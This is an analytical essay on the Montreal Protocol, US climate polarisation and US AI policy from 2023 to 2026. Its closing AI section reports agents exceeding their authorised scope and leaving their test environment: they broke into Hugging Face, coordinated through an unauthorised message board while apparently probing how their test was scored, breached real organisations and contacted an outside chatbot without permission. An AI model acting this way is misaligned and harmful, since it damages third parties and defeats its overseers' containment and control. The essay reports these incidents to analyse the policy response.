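In May 1985 three scientists from the British Antarctic Survey reported that springtime ozone over their station at Halley Bay was about 40% lower than in the 1960s. They had hesitated to publish such a strange result. The American and Japanese satellite teams had the best instruments but did not announce the discovery. Benedick, the chief American negotiator, told the Senate in *The Case of the Montreal Protocol* (2005) that the satellites had missed the collapse because their computers automatically rejected readings so far below the predictions. NASA scientists have since said that their software flagged the low readings for checking and did not discard them.

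No model had predicted the Antarctic ozone hole. Benedick points out that chlorine over Antarctica had roughly tripled from its natural level with no visible effect on ozone before it crossed a threshold at about two parts per billion. A government watching only for harm would have seen none until ozone began to collapse.

The ozone hole was an unusually good focusing event because newspapers could print a picture of it. But when diplomats met in Montreal in September 1987, scientists were still arguing about whether chlorine or natural changes in the polar winds had caused the hole.

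### What scientists had and had not proved by September 1987

Albritton and Benedick both took part in the process, and they give similar accounts of the evidence on the day governments signed.

| Question | Evidence on 16 September 1987 |
| --- | --- |
| Could CFCs destroy stratospheric ozone? | Laboratory chemistry and theory strongly supported this |
| What would happen if CFC use kept growing? | At 3% growth a year, models predicted a loss of about 10% within 75 years |
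| What if countries froze emissions? | Models predicted an average loss of at most about 2%, but 4% at 40° north and up to 7% at 60° north |
| Had the ozone layer thinned outside Antarctica? | Disputed. Ground stations had recorded a 4% fall in the 1980s, and a satellite a 13% fall at high altitudes and latitudes |
| Had CFCs caused the Antarctic hole? | Unknown |
| Was more ultraviolet light reaching the ground? | No evidence. The few measurements showed a decrease |

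The ozone measurements roughly matched the theory, but there were good reasons to distrust them. The satellite's sensor drifted, dust from a volcanic eruption in 1982 had interfered with some ground readings, and six or seven years was a short time in which to find a trend. At existing levels of emissions, the models predicted no measurable global losses for at least another twenty years. But in the models CFCs stayed in the air for about a century, so ozone would keep falling for some time even after emissions stopped completely. A small cut in emissions soon would therefore do more good than a large one later.

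Participants disagree about how much the ozone hole mattered. "The hole changed everything," Rowland said in *46 Nations Agree on Pact to Protect Ozone Layer*, a Los Angeles Times report on the signing. Albritton writes that negotiators kept it out of their formal case because scientists had not agreed on its cause, and Benedick says that most scientists considered it an anomaly. Both accounts can be true, because the diplomats argued from the models while the hole made politicians, executives and the public willing to listen. Maxwell and Briscoe call the hole a political trigger, if not a scientific one.

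Stronger evidence soon followed. About two weeks after the signing, an expedition that had flown instruments through the hole reported high levels of reactive chlorine there. The Senate ratified the treaty on 14 March 1988. The next day, an international panel concluded that ozone over the northern hemisphere had fallen by 1.7% to 3% since 1969 and that CFCs were the likely cause. The loss was greater than the models behind the treaty had predicted.

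### A treaty built to be revised

American negotiators had asked for cuts of 95% and the European Community had wanted a freeze, but they agreed to cut by half. The *Montreal Protocol on Substances that Deplete the Ozone Layer* (UK Foreign and Commonwealth Office, 1990) froze consumption of five CFCs at 1986 levels from mid-1989, then cut it to 80% of that level from July 1993 and 50% from July 1998. It also froze consumption of three halons, related chemicals used in fire extinguishers, from 1992. Developing countries that used very little of these chemicals could delay each step by ten years.

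The provisions for changing these limits were more original than the limits themselves. Starting in 1990, and at least every four years after that, the parties had to reassess the controls using reports from expert panels. They could then tighten the cuts by consensus or, failing that, by a two-thirds majority of countries that together accounted for at least half of consumption. The decision would bind every party after six months, without each parliament having to ratify a new treaty. A government that doubted the theory was not committing itself forever, because the same majority rules could in principle have loosened the limits, and the last cut would lapse if countries with two-thirds of consumption voted it down.

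The protocol also banned imports of the listed chemicals from countries that had not joined. A firm could not escape the limits by moving its factory abroad and shipping the product back, and a country outside the treaty would lose most of its customers.

In June 1990 the parties met in London and agreed to end CFC production by 2000. They also set up a fund for poorer countries, and over time they extended the list of controlled chemicals from eight to more than 90. Falkner (2005), who studied these revisions, calls the 1987 agreement a partial and in many ways unsatisfactory solution. That is fair, since a 50% cut would not have closed the ozone hole. But demanding a complete ban in 1987 would probably have produced no treaty, and the modest treaty created the panels and votes that countries later used to strengthen it.

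### The American calculation

The Reagan administration was divided over the protocol. Some officials accepted a freeze but opposed any cuts, and one proposal was that people could protect themselves with hats and sunglasses. The Senate had voted 80–2 for strong action. According to Benedick, the deadlock was broken by a study from the president's Council of Economic Advisers, which found that preventing skin cancer deaths was worth far more than the controls would cost. Reagan then personally decided in favour of a strong treaty.

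The EPA reached the same conclusion. It estimated that the protocol would bring the United States $3,575 billion in benefits at a cost of $21 billion, in 1985 dollars. If the United States made the cuts alone, the benefits would still be $1,373 billion for the same cost. Most of the benefit would come from preventing about five million skin cancer deaths among Americans by 2165.

These estimates are open to doubt because they count deaths nearly two centuries ahead and discount them at a low rate. Sunstein also draws on a 1997 Canadian study that put the benefits for the entire world at about $1,130 billion, less than a third of what the EPA had claimed for the United States alone. Much of the difference arises because the Canadian study stopped at 2060. But the EPA would have had to overstate the benefits of acting alone by a factor of 65 for the true benefits to fall below the costs, and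 the costs turned out to be lower than the agency expected.

If the United States had acted alone, it would have delayed the loss of ozone but prevented little of it in the long run. The EPA expected the ozone layer to be 15.7% thinner by 2050 without controls and 10.4% thinner if only the United States cut its emissions. By 2100 the loss would be 50% without controls and 49% with American cuts alone, because other countries' emissions would have outweighed those cuts. With the Montreal Protocol, it would be 1.2%. This explains why the United States fought hard for a treaty even though it had good reason to act alone.

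### When and why DuPont changed sides

DuPont changed its position twice, accepting an international limit on CFC production in September 1986 and announcing in March 1988 that it would stop making CFCs.

Two DuPont scientists had laid the groundwork for the first change that summer. Using much the same models as everyone else, they found that growth in CFC production would significantly reduce ozone under nearly every assumption they tried. DuPont's managers also expected that if the company did nothing, strict American regulation would hurt it while its European competitors carried on. CFCs were no longer a good business either, because the spray-can ban had left American factories with too much capacity and prices after inflation had barely moved for a decade. Substitutes would sell for five to ten times as much, and only a few large companies had the skill to make them. Buyers could easily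 afford the higher price, since the gas is a small part of the cost of a refrigerator. But none would pay it while ordinary CFCs were available, so DuPont needed governments to create a market for substitutes.

DuPont had only identified candidate substitutes for CFCs before the Montreal treaty, although some later accounts, including one in the newsletter theoptionspace, say it had already developed profitable ones. Even in March 1988, the company said that replacements for refrigeration were at least five years away, according to *Phase-Out of CFCs Poses Challenge to Chemical Industry* in the Los Angeles Times. DuPont also did not push for deep cuts at Montreal, although Smith (1998) describes it as lobbying for a stronger treaty from 1986. Maxwell and Briscoe found that it still argued for a limit on CFCs without an immediate reduction, and accepted the 50% cut mainly because domestic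 rules might have been worse.

Richard Heckert, DuPont's chairman, confirmed as much in early March 1988 when he told three senators that the science did not justify dramatic reductions. Three weeks later he reversed himself, as *Du Pont Will Stop Making Ozone Killers*, also in the Los Angeles Times, reported. The company was giving up $600 million a year in sales. Executives said that the new report on ozone losses had persuaded them and that nobody had discussed the finances that week. Maxwell and Briscoe doubt this account, noting that DuPont had seen its future in substitutes since 1986. Its commercial interest explains why it was able to change its mind. The evidence explains the timing better, since nothing in the refrigerant market changed in those three weeks.

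### Climate before the parties divided

Scientists had known since the nineteenth century that carbon dioxide traps heat, but global warming became a political issue in the United States only in the hot summer of 1988. George H. W. Bush, the Republican candidate for president, promised that year to fight the greenhouse effect with "the White House effect". In 1992 his administration signed the UN Framework Convention on Climate Change after making sure that it contained no binding limits on emissions, and the United States became the first industrialised country to ratify it.

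On 25 July 1997 the US Senate voted 95–0 for a resolution by Robert Byrd, a Democrat from the coal state of West Virginia, and Chuck Hagel, a Republican from Nebraska. The resolution opposed any agreement that would limit the emissions of rich countries without also committing developing countries to limits in the same period, or that would seriously harm the American economy. George W. Bush later cited the vote as a consensus against the Kyoto Protocol, which set limits for rich countries only. But the Senate voted more than four months before negotiators finished that treaty, and some senators who backed the resolution wanted a climate agreement that included China and India. Bill Clinton's administration signed the protocol in 1998 but never sent it to the Senate.

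The economic estimates were nearly the reverse of those for ozone. William Nordhaus and Joseph Boyer, in *Warming the World* (2000), calculated that Kyoto would cost the United States about $325 billion and bring it about $12 billion in benefits. Sunstein thinks that estimates like these largely explain why the United States led on ozone and refused on climate. Magraw (2008), an environmental lawyer, replied that cost-benefit analysis cannot be meaningfully applied to climate change, and that Sunstein had underestimated how many more human activities cause climate change than ozone depletion. Sunstein's claim was about what officials believed, so it does not depend on the figures being right. But the figures depended partly on method, and the benefits of cutting emissions would have looked much larger if economists had counted climate damage over two centuries at a low discount rate, as the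 EPA did with skin cancer.

Some Republicans kept supporting limits on emissions for another decade. In 2003 John McCain, a Republican, and Joe Lieberman, a Democrat, proposed a bill to cap emissions and let firms trade permits. It won 43 votes in the Senate, six of them Republican. In 2009 the House passed a similar scheme by 219 to 212 with eight Republican votes, but the Senate never voted on it. No Republican in either chamber voted for the Inflation Reduction Act of 2022, which subsidised clean energy.

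### How far the voters moved apart

Overall public concern about global warming has risen and fallen without a steady trend for most of the period. In Gallup's polls, about 30% of American adults worried "a great deal" about it in 1990, 40% in 2000 and 28% in 2010. The share reached a record 46% in 2020 and was 44% in March 2026. These averages don't show how the gap between the parties changed. The figures in the table below are also from Gallup, but the last two rows use a different question.

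| Year | Statement | Democrats | Republicans |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1997 | The effects of global warming have begun | about 50% | about 50% |
| 2001 | The same | 60% | 49% |
| 2008 | The same | 76% | 42% |
| 2010 | The same | 70% | 29% |
| 2018 | The same | 82% | 34% |
| 2018 | Human activity is the main cause of warming | 89% | 35% |
| 2026 | The same | 90% | 28% |

The 2026 figures come from *Concerns about climate change remain high but politicized, says Gallup* (2026), a summary by NCSE, an organisation that defends the teaching of climate science and evolution. Gallup interviewed about 1,000 people, so each party's figure could easily be off by five points or more. The Miami Herald (2026) reported that only 6% of Republicans worried a great deal. Democrats have averaged 69% since 2017, according to Global Government Forum's *Climate change concern among US citizens at near-record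 high* (2026). In a Pew survey of 3,524 adults the same month, 87% of Democrats and 31% of Republicans wanted the federal government to do more.

### Explaining the split

In *The Politicization of Climate Change and Polarization in the American Public's Views*, McCright and Dunlap (2011) combined ten Gallup polls from 2001 to 2010 and found that the gap between Democrats and Republicans had widened. Better-educated Democrats were more likely than less-educated ones to accept the scientific consensus and worry about warming, but among Republicans education had a weaker or opposite effect. This is evidence against the view that voters disagree because some of them have not heard the facts.

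The two sociologists trace the division to an organised campaign. McCright (2009) notes in *Social Bases of Climate Change* that conservative think tanks and fossil-fuel companies promoted a small number of dissenting scientists, most of whom benefited from their ties to those groups. Republican politicians took up the doubts, and their voters followed. In their reply, *The Unbearable Lightness of Politics*, Antonio and Brulle (2011) stress that the split over climate is part of a wider polarisation over government and markets.

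Dan Kahan and colleagues offered a psychological explanation in *The polarizing impact of science literacy and numeracy on perceived climate change risks* (2012). They tested 1,540 American adults on basic science and on reasoning with numbers, and asked how serious a risk climate change was. The correlations between scores and perceived risk were close to zero and slightly negative (−0.05 for science literacy and −0.09 for numeracy), whereas they should have been positive if ignorance caused the lack of concern. Higher scores went with slightly more perceived risk among people who favoured equality and collective responsibility, but with less among people who favoured hierarchy and free markets, so the two groups disagreed most at the highest scores.

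Kahan argued that one person's opinion has no effect on the climate, but disagreeing with their group can lose them friends, so it makes sense for them to use their abilities to defend the group's view. Psychologists call this *motivated reasoning*, which means weighing evidence to reach a conclusion one already prefers.

A third group of researchers emphasises cues from party leaders, which show supporters where the party stands. Few people study climate science for themselves, and following a cue takes less effort. In experiments that Geoffrey Cohen published in 2003, students judged a welfare policy mainly by which party was said to support it, even when its content ran against their own ideology, and denied that this had influenced them. Deborah Guber's *A Cooling Climate for Change* (2013) compared Gallup polls from 1990, 2000 and 2010. Over those twenty years, party became a much better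 predictor of concern, and global warming divided the parties more clearly than other issues did. But voters sorted themselves by party only as they acquired information and learned what their leaders thought.

In a 2012 study, Robert Brulle and two colleagues tested possible causes of changes in public concern about climate change. They combined 74 surveys into a quarterly index of concern from 2002 to 2010. Statements and votes in Congress, the economy, and the amount of news coverage all affected the index. Extreme weather had no detectable effect, and the publication of scientific findings had very little.

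Kahan's theory and the cue theory both predict that informed people will be more divided, so his survey cannot show which is right. Someone who scores well on a science quiz probably also follows politics and knows the party line. The timing of changes in opinion fits the cue theory better. People's basic values change slowly, yet Republican agreement that warming had begun fell by 13 points between 2008 and 2010, when a Democratic president was promoting a law to cap emissions. Agreement also fell by 6 points among Democrats, so the recession, or a scandal over climate scientists' leaked emails, probably had some influence. Cues alone do not explain why people accept a leader's view on one subject and ignore it on another, and identity may well be part of the reason.

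In a 2019 review, James Druckman and Mary McGrath raised a more basic objection to motivated reasoning as an explanation. A Republican who wants the right answer but trusts different experts than a Democrat does will respond to a report just as a Republican protecting an identity would. In most studies, researchers cannot tell the two apart. The difference matters because a trusted messenger could persuade the first person but perhaps not the second.

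Researchers also disagree about whose cues mattered. McCright and Dunlap point to conservative sceptics. Eric Merkley and Dominik Stecula, who analysed decades of news coverage with text-classification software, found that messages of denial from Republican politicians were fairly rare in the mainstream press, while statements of concern from Democrats were common and increasing. They argue that many Republican voters reacted against Democrats such as Al Gore, whose film about warming came out in 2006. Their sample provides less evidence about talk radio and partisan websites, where sceptics were easier to hear. Benedick, who had told his delegation never to exaggerate the case for protecting ozone, blames environmental groups for overstating the danger of warming after 1988. He offers no data, and activists' alarm cannot have been the whole cause, since the parties' voters still agreed in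 1997.

### The reversals of 2025 and 2026

American climate policy now depends heavily on which party holds the presidency. Joe Biden rejoined the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate accord, in 2021, and Donald Trump ordered the country out of it for the second time on his first day back in office in January 2025. In July 2025 a tax law passed without Democratic votes ended subsidies for electric cars and began to phase out those for wind and solar power. In January 2026 Trump also ordered withdrawal from the 1992 Framework Convention.

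The following month the EPA repealed its 2009 finding that greenhouse gases endanger public health, which was the legal basis for federal limits on vehicle emissions. The finding rested on a part of the Clean Air Act worded nearly the same as the 1977 ozone amendment. Both provisions required only that officials could reasonably anticipate harm. The agency based the repeal mainly on a narrower reading of its powers, and states and environmental groups sued. Insurance Journal's *Americans Doubt Countries Will Do Enough to Tame Climate Change* (2026) reports that 69% of Democrats think the United States and other countries will do too little about climate change, up 18 points from four years earlier.

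### Which differences mattered most

Cost is the strongest explanation for the 1990s. Democratic and Republican voters hardly differed on warming in 1997, and senators of both parties still voted unanimously against bearing costs that developing countries would escape, so partisanship cannot explain the vote. Cost also helps explain why Britain and the United States swapped positions between ozone and climate, a reversal that Orszag and Dinan (2008) single out in *Comment on Of Montreal and Kyoto*. Britain resisted limits on CFCs, which its largest chemical company exported, but favoured limits on greenhouse gases when its power stations were switching from coal to gas anyway.

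The cost of replacing CFCs depended on the substitutes and who made them. Fewer than half a dozen large companies dominated CFC production, and they expected to sell the replacements too. Each user bore so little of the extra expense that few had much reason to fight. Maxwell and Briscoe warned in 1997 that climate policy would have the opposite structure, with concentrated costs and dispersed benefits. A coal company cannot easily switch to solar, and almost every business burns fuel.

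The visibility of the harm seems to matter less than people often suppose. The hole in the ozone layer hurried negotiators, but Americans had given up spray cans a decade earlier, before any damage was visible. European governments knew about the hole in 1985 and still resisted cuts for two more years. Floods and heatwaves have since made climate change far more visible than ozone loss was, but the gap between the parties has not closed.

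The ozone and climate cases differ in so many ways that comparing them cannot separate these causes, but a third case helps. When manufacturers gave up CFCs, many turned to hydrofluorocarbons (HFCs), which do not deplete the ozone layer but are powerful greenhouse gases. In 2016 the parties to the Montreal Protocol agreed to phase them down, as *How the Montreal Protocol Put the Stratospheric Ozone Layer on the Path* (2025) describes. Although this was climate policy during the most polarised period on record, in December 2020 Trump signed a law cutting American HFC use, part of a much larger spending bill, and in September 2022 the Senate ratified the agreement by 69 to 27, with 21 Republicans in favour. American chemical companies held patents on the next generation of refrigerants and had lobbied for the agreement.

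So agreement on climate was still possible despite polarisation where a few producers stood to gain and most voters had never heard of the chemical. Polarisation seems to have mattered more where the issue was well known. Solar panel prices fell by about 90% in the 2010s, which should have weakened the objection about cost, but Congress still cut solar subsidies in 2025 on a party-line vote. Some of that opposition is ordinary disagreement about whether a cheap technology needs a subsidy. But Republicans were also no more willing in 2026 than in 2018 to say that people are causing the warming, a question that doesn't depend on the price of solar panels.

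## How the United States responded to warning signs from AI, 2023 to 2026

American policy on AI changed direction with the presidency, as climate policy had. In October 2023 Joe Biden ordered companies training the largest AI models to report their training runs and safety tests to the government. Donald Trump rescinded the order on his first day back in office in January 2025. The reporting requirements lapsed at once because Congress had never written them into law.

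In late 2023 Chuck Schumer, then the Senate majority leader, held nine closed forums on AI, which led to a report the following year. The report recommended spending at least $32 billion over three years on AI development and safeguards, according to WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI as Democrats hope to move quickly*. Several bipartisan AI bills then failed. In *The Next Senate Leader Must Avoid Closed-Door Hearings on AI*, Hickok and Rotenberg (2026) partly blame the secrecy, arguing that without public hearings few people understood why the bills mattered. They are not neutral, since they had asked for open hearings at the time. Schumer blamed Republicans for leaving the negotiations.

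### California and the fight over state rules

California came closest to limiting *frontier AI*, the most capable general-purpose models at a given time. In August 2024 its legislature passed SB 1047, a bill by Democratic state senator Scott Wiener. Developers of models that cost more than $100 million to train would have had to take reasonable care to prevent mass casualties or at least $500 million of damage, keep the ability to shut a model down, and hire outside auditors. Governor Gavin Newsom, also a Democrat, vetoed it on 29 September. He agreed that California should not wait for a catastrophe but objected that the bill singled out models by size and cost, when a smaller model in a sensitive setting might be more dangerous.

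Newsom then asked a group of academics for advice. One of the group's three leaders, the computer scientist Fei-Fei Li, had opposed SB 1047. In June 2025 the group published the *California Report on Frontier AI Policy*, which argued that governments can sometimes act on well-founded predictions before anyone observes the harm. But it mainly recommended ways to produce evidence, such as publishing safety practices, protecting whistleblowers, reporting incidents and letting outsiders assess risks.

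Wiener rewrote another bill, SB 53, along these lines, and Newsom signed it exactly a year after the veto. Since January 2026 large developers have had to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risks and report certain serious incidents to the state, usually within 15 days. The law does not require audits or a shutdown switch, and it sets no general standard of care. New York passed a similar law, the RAISE Act, which takes effect in January 2027. Illinois legislators went further in May 2026 with SB 315, which would also require independent audits.

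Republican leaders in Congress had meanwhile tried to stop states from regulating AI. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99–1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Like the 95–0 climate vote of 1997, this vote made senators look more united than they were. Ted Cruz, the moratorium's chief supporter in the Senate, voted to remove it once he had lost, and no senator was voting for a particular safeguard.

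Trump tried again by executive order in December 2025. He told the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states that kept burdensome ones. A president cannot repeal a state law, and SB 53 took effect three weeks later. But pressure could still stop bills that had not passed. In February 2026 the White House told the leader of Utah's Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to a transparency bill by Doug Fiefia, a Republican. A House committee had approved the bill without dissent, but it died in the Senate, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026).

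### Claude Mythos Preview and the June order

Until spring 2026, the administration treated regulation as a bigger danger than AI models. Then the AI company Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview, a model so good at finding security flaws that federal officials wanted agencies to use it on their own networks. In April the White House chief of staff, Susie Wiles, and other officials met Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei. Insurance Journal's *Trump Takes Hands-Off Approach to AI Cybersecurity in New Order* (2026) reports that Mythos led the administration to speed up work it had already begun on an AI policy.

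In May, Trump postponed a ceremony for signing an AI order because he had concerns about the policy. He signed a revised version on 2 June (O'Brien, *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, 2026). An earlier draft had asked developers to give the government access to advanced models 90 days before release, and the final order shortened this to about a month (Defense One, *Trump signs business-friendlier version of AI executive order*, 2026). Compliance is voluntary, and the order expressly creates no "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" (quoted in Built In, *Trump’s AI Oversight Executive Order, Explained*).

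Most of the order concerns defence. The White House fact sheet, *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026), begins with instructions to protect military and civilian government networks. The order also aims to give states, local governments and operators of critical infrastructure easier access to AI security tools. The order could not provide new money for this, because only Congress can.

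The main testing body is the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), a part of the Commerce Department that grew out of the AI Safety Institute founded by the Biden administration. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine (2026) notes that CAISI already had voluntary agreements to test major developers' models for cyber, biological and chemical risks before release. A security executive told CPO Magazine that the order expanded "the national-security audience, not the legal authority".

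Three months later, outsiders still could not read the rules for these reviews. On 9 September, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Coalition Letter re Public Release of WH AI Framework* (2026) asked Trump to publish them. Officials have good reason to keep particular security flaws secret, but much less reason to hide how they decide which models to examine. Secrecy also makes it hard for voters or legislators to tell whether the reviews have found anything, and similar secrecy was part of the problem with the missile gap.

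### The break-in at Hugging Face

An *AI agent* is an AI system that carries out multi-step tasks with software tools and little human direction. From 11 to 13 July 2026, agents that OpenAI was testing broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a company whose website developers use to share AI models and data. Hugging Face made the attack public on 16 July without knowing who was responsible. OpenAI concluded on 20 July that its agents were probably responsible and disclosed this the next day.

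On 26 August OpenAI published a technical report and METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI models, published its own investigation. METR found that about 1,200 agents that were supposed to be isolated from one another had exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files on an unauthorised message board. About 700 joined the attack. METR judged that they were mainly trying to find out how the test was scored, and were less interested in stealing the answers.

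OpenAI said that the test "prompts models to pursue advanced exploitation", according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). So the break-in is weak evidence that an agent would attack a company while doing ordinary office work, but much better evidence that a leading developer could fail to contain its agents or notice what they were doing. The test's instructions don't explain why hundreds of agents cooperated through a channel their developer had not provided.

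On 30 July Anthropic disclosed similar failures, in which three of its models had breached three real organisations during badly configured security tests going back to April. It disclosed a fourth incident in September. Developers run security tests to find out whether a model is dangerous. Like the biologists at Asilomar, they risked releasing the hazard they were testing for, but they had no equivalent of NIH's graded containment rules.

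### Pauses and a voluntary accord

The companies acted fastest. On 7 August OpenAI said it could not rule out that its next model, GPT-6 Astra, had reached "Critical", the highest level of cyber risk in its internal safety policy, and it paused work on Astra that did not meet stricter controls. On 18 August it announced that it had paused some reinforcement learning, a form of training by trial and reward, for two weeks. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August. Anthropic stopped its external cyber tests and suspended riskier kinds of training for several weeks.

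OpenAI's August pause was short. It rated Astra Critical on 1 September and began releasing the model two days later, with restrictions on its cyber abilities. On 20 September, an agent in a training run reached an outside chatbot without permission. OpenAI then announced a second pause, saying it would stop all other training, testing and use of its most capable models that involved software tools until it was confident in additional safeguards. The Associated Press linked the decision to earlier incidents in which agents had probed government websites. OpenAI also shelved the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests.

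These pauses delayed the companies' work and probably cost them money. But each company decided for itself when a risk was serious enough to stop work and when it was safe to start again, and it could change its own rules. In February 2026 Anthropic had dropped a pledge to pause development whenever it lacked adequate safeguards, and said it would no longer pause without a significant lead over its competitors.

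Amodei addressed this problem in an essay of 12 September, "We Must Pace the Frontier". He proposed that outside evaluators work inside AI companies, that the industry coordinate its pace, and that governments cooperate globally. Anthropic committed only to the first, which it could do alone. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, promised to match that commitment. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta implied that an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, though Meta had delayed one of its models over safety and security concerns. An agreement among competitors to slow down might also break antitrust law, so companies would probably need the government's help even if they all wanted one.

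Trump rejected new guardrails that month, but on 29 September he and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies promised internal controls, an external auditor and a board committee to oversee them. Trump called the accord "morally binding", but nobody can enforce it in court. It might still have some effect, because an auditor's warning would be hard for a board to ignore, and regulators can sometimes punish companies for deceiving the public about their practices.

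By early December, governments and companies had adopted these main measures.

| Measure | Does it bind developers? | What it does |
| --- | --- | --- |
| California's SB 53, since January 2026 | Yes | Requires safety plans and incident reports |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Yes | Similar, with faster incident reports |
| Trump's order of 2 June 2026 | No, only federal agencies | Mostly cyber defence, plus voluntary early access to models |
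| Company pauses, August and September 2026 | No | Temporarily limit development |
| White House Accord, 29 September 2026 | No | Promises internal controls and outside audits |

The binding rules in this table require companies to disclose information, and only the voluntary pauses limited development.

### What Congress proposed

On 4 June, two days after Trump's order, Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, released a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* shows that its frontier provisions closely followed the laws in California, New York and Illinois. The draft added federal licensing for auditors called independent verification organisations. In exchange, it would have stopped states for three years from specifically regulating how companies develop AI models, though states could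 still have regulated how people use AI.

The sponsors split up the draft because a single bill would have gone to as many as eight House committees. *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026) reports that the House Science Committee approved its share in July, but that nothing had reached the floor by 17 September. The safety rules became the FRONTIER Act, which Obernolte and Trahan introduced on 23 July. One of its supporters, the Indiana Republican Erin Houchin, cited the AI that had escaped its developer's test environment that week. But most of the bill's ideas had been public since June, so the incident drew attention to an existing plan.

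*Section-by-Section Summary FRONTIER Act* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) describes a bill under which duties grow with a company's size. Every developer of a frontier model, meaning one trained with more than 10²⁶ computing operations, would have to publish a report on each new model and notify the government of serious safety incidents. Companies with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI development spending over three years would also have to publish a safety plan and undergo annual audits. The largest companies, with revenue above $5 billion and AI spending of at least $10 billion, would have to give a licensed verifier continuing access to their records.

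The commerce secretary could also suspend the development, release or internal use of a model that posed an "imminent catastrophic risk". A catastrophic risk here means a foreseeable and material risk that the model would contribute to at least 50 deaths or serious injuries, or $1 billion of damage, in one incident. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. The developer could demand a hearing, at which the secretary would have to justify the order. No other federal official could restrict a model on these grounds.

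This would be the first real federal power to stop frontier development, but it would be hard to use against an unverified risk. The Hugging Face break-in would probably have counted as a loss of control that OpenAI had to report, but to suspend the model, the secretary would have needed to show that something far worse was imminent. Without an accepted probability of catastrophe, the verifiers would also struggle to judge whether a company had reduced a model's catastrophic risk enough for the model's expected benefits to outweigh that risk.

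On the same day, Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced the AI Kill Switch Act. It would require companies to keep the ability to shut down their most powerful systems, and it would let the Department of Homeland Security order a slowdown or shutdown after certain incidents. The bill excludes incidents that occur during structured testing and covers only systems that a company offers to others, so it might not have applied to the break-in, which began in a test of an unreleased model. The system must also have earned at least $500 million in the previous year, which seems to exempt a new model at first.

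Senators tried to write a bill of their own in September. On the 10th, Gold reported that members of both parties might introduce one within a week (*Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill*, 2026). A day later she reported that they disagreed about how far to go (*Disagreements reemerge in bipartisan AI safety talks*, 2026). Reuters' *US Senators Mull Pact Requiring AI Giants to Prevent Catastrophic Risks* (2026) reported that they were debating a "duty of care", which would let the commerce secretary ask developers to prove that they were taking reasonable steps to prevent harm. This resembled a central requirement of SB 1047.

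John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, wanted a simple requirement for a kill switch that companies would control. He said a broader AI bill would be impossible before the November elections and probably afterwards (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Congress’ AI safety window is closing*). On 29 September, Cruz and Amy Klobuchar, the Minnesota Democrat negotiating with him, confirmed that their talks had stalled (Everett and Gold, 2026, *Bipartisan AI safety talks stall out in Senate*). In October, after senators had gone home to campaign, Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on Cruz's committee, published a framework for federal standards and continuous testing (MeriTalk, *Cantwell Releases Governance Framework for Frontier AI*).

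The table shows where the main proposals stood at the start of December. It draws partly on *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) and *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (Crowell & Moring, 2026).

| Proposal | Effect on developers | Position in early December 2026 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| FRONTIER Act | Audits, incident reports, emergency suspension | In a House committee, with Trahan rewriting it |
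| AI Kill Switch Act | Shutdown ability, federal shutdown orders | In a House committee, with Lieu pressing for a vote before January |
| Cruz–Klobuchar talks | Possibly a duty of care | No agreed bill, and Cruz hoping for agreement in the next Congress |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | A ban on releasing superintelligence, and a pause in advanced development until a new agency exists | Introduced in both chambers in September, but not passed by either |

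House Republicans still hoped to pass an AI bill before Democrats took over the chamber on 3 January. Vedomosti, a Russian newspaper, reported that the bill would give CAISI $100 million a year from 2027 to 2029. The money would pay for testing and standards, which are not defences or limits themselves but could inform either.

The sponsors of the FRONTIER Act increasingly disagreed over preemption. As introduced, the bill would stop states from adding their own requirements for transparency, audits and incident reports on frontier AI. Sacha Haworth of the Tech Oversight Project, a group critical of large technology companies, had said that the June draft "replaces a state floor with a federal ceiling" (Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*). In June, 203 state legislators, including Fiefia, signed a letter opposing the draft's three-year freeze. In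 November, Trahan proposed overriding only weaker state laws and requiring audits and disclosure when companies use AI to build new models with little human involvement. Obernolte had not agreed, and Lau and colleagues report that Trahan might go ahead without him.

This dispute over preemption had helped to stall the recombinant DNA bills in 1977 and 1978. In both periods, legislators largely agreed on what the regulated laboratories should do. Sam Liccardo, a California Democrat, told Saxena that both large developers and safety advocates already supported disclosure and outside audits. Preemption is harder to settle because one side expects states to permanently lose the right to set stricter rules, while the other expects companies to permanently lose protection from fifty sets of rules.

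### When a warning leads to action

Writers on AI governance call an event like the Hugging Face break-in a *warning shot* if it alerts people to a larger danger while there is still time to act. A warning shot is both a focusing event and a warning sign. Many of these writers have expected such an event to break the political deadlock.

In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the American political scientist John Kingdon gave the standard account of why a crisis sometimes changes policy and often doesn't. He described three streams that develop largely independently: people come to recognise a problem, specialists work out proposals, and political conditions shift with the public mood or with who holds office. When the three come together, a "policy window" opens briefly, and someone has to be ready to push a proposal through it.

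In July 2026 the first two streams were in place. The break-in was a recognisable problem, and the June draft was a detailed proposal with sponsors from both parties. The politics were unfavourable because the president opposed binding rules and an election was four months away. Democrats won both chambers in November, which improved the prospects for legislation in 2027, but Trump kept his veto. Kingdon's theory describes this well but is less useful for prediction, because observers can usually judge whether a window was open only after they know whether a law passed.

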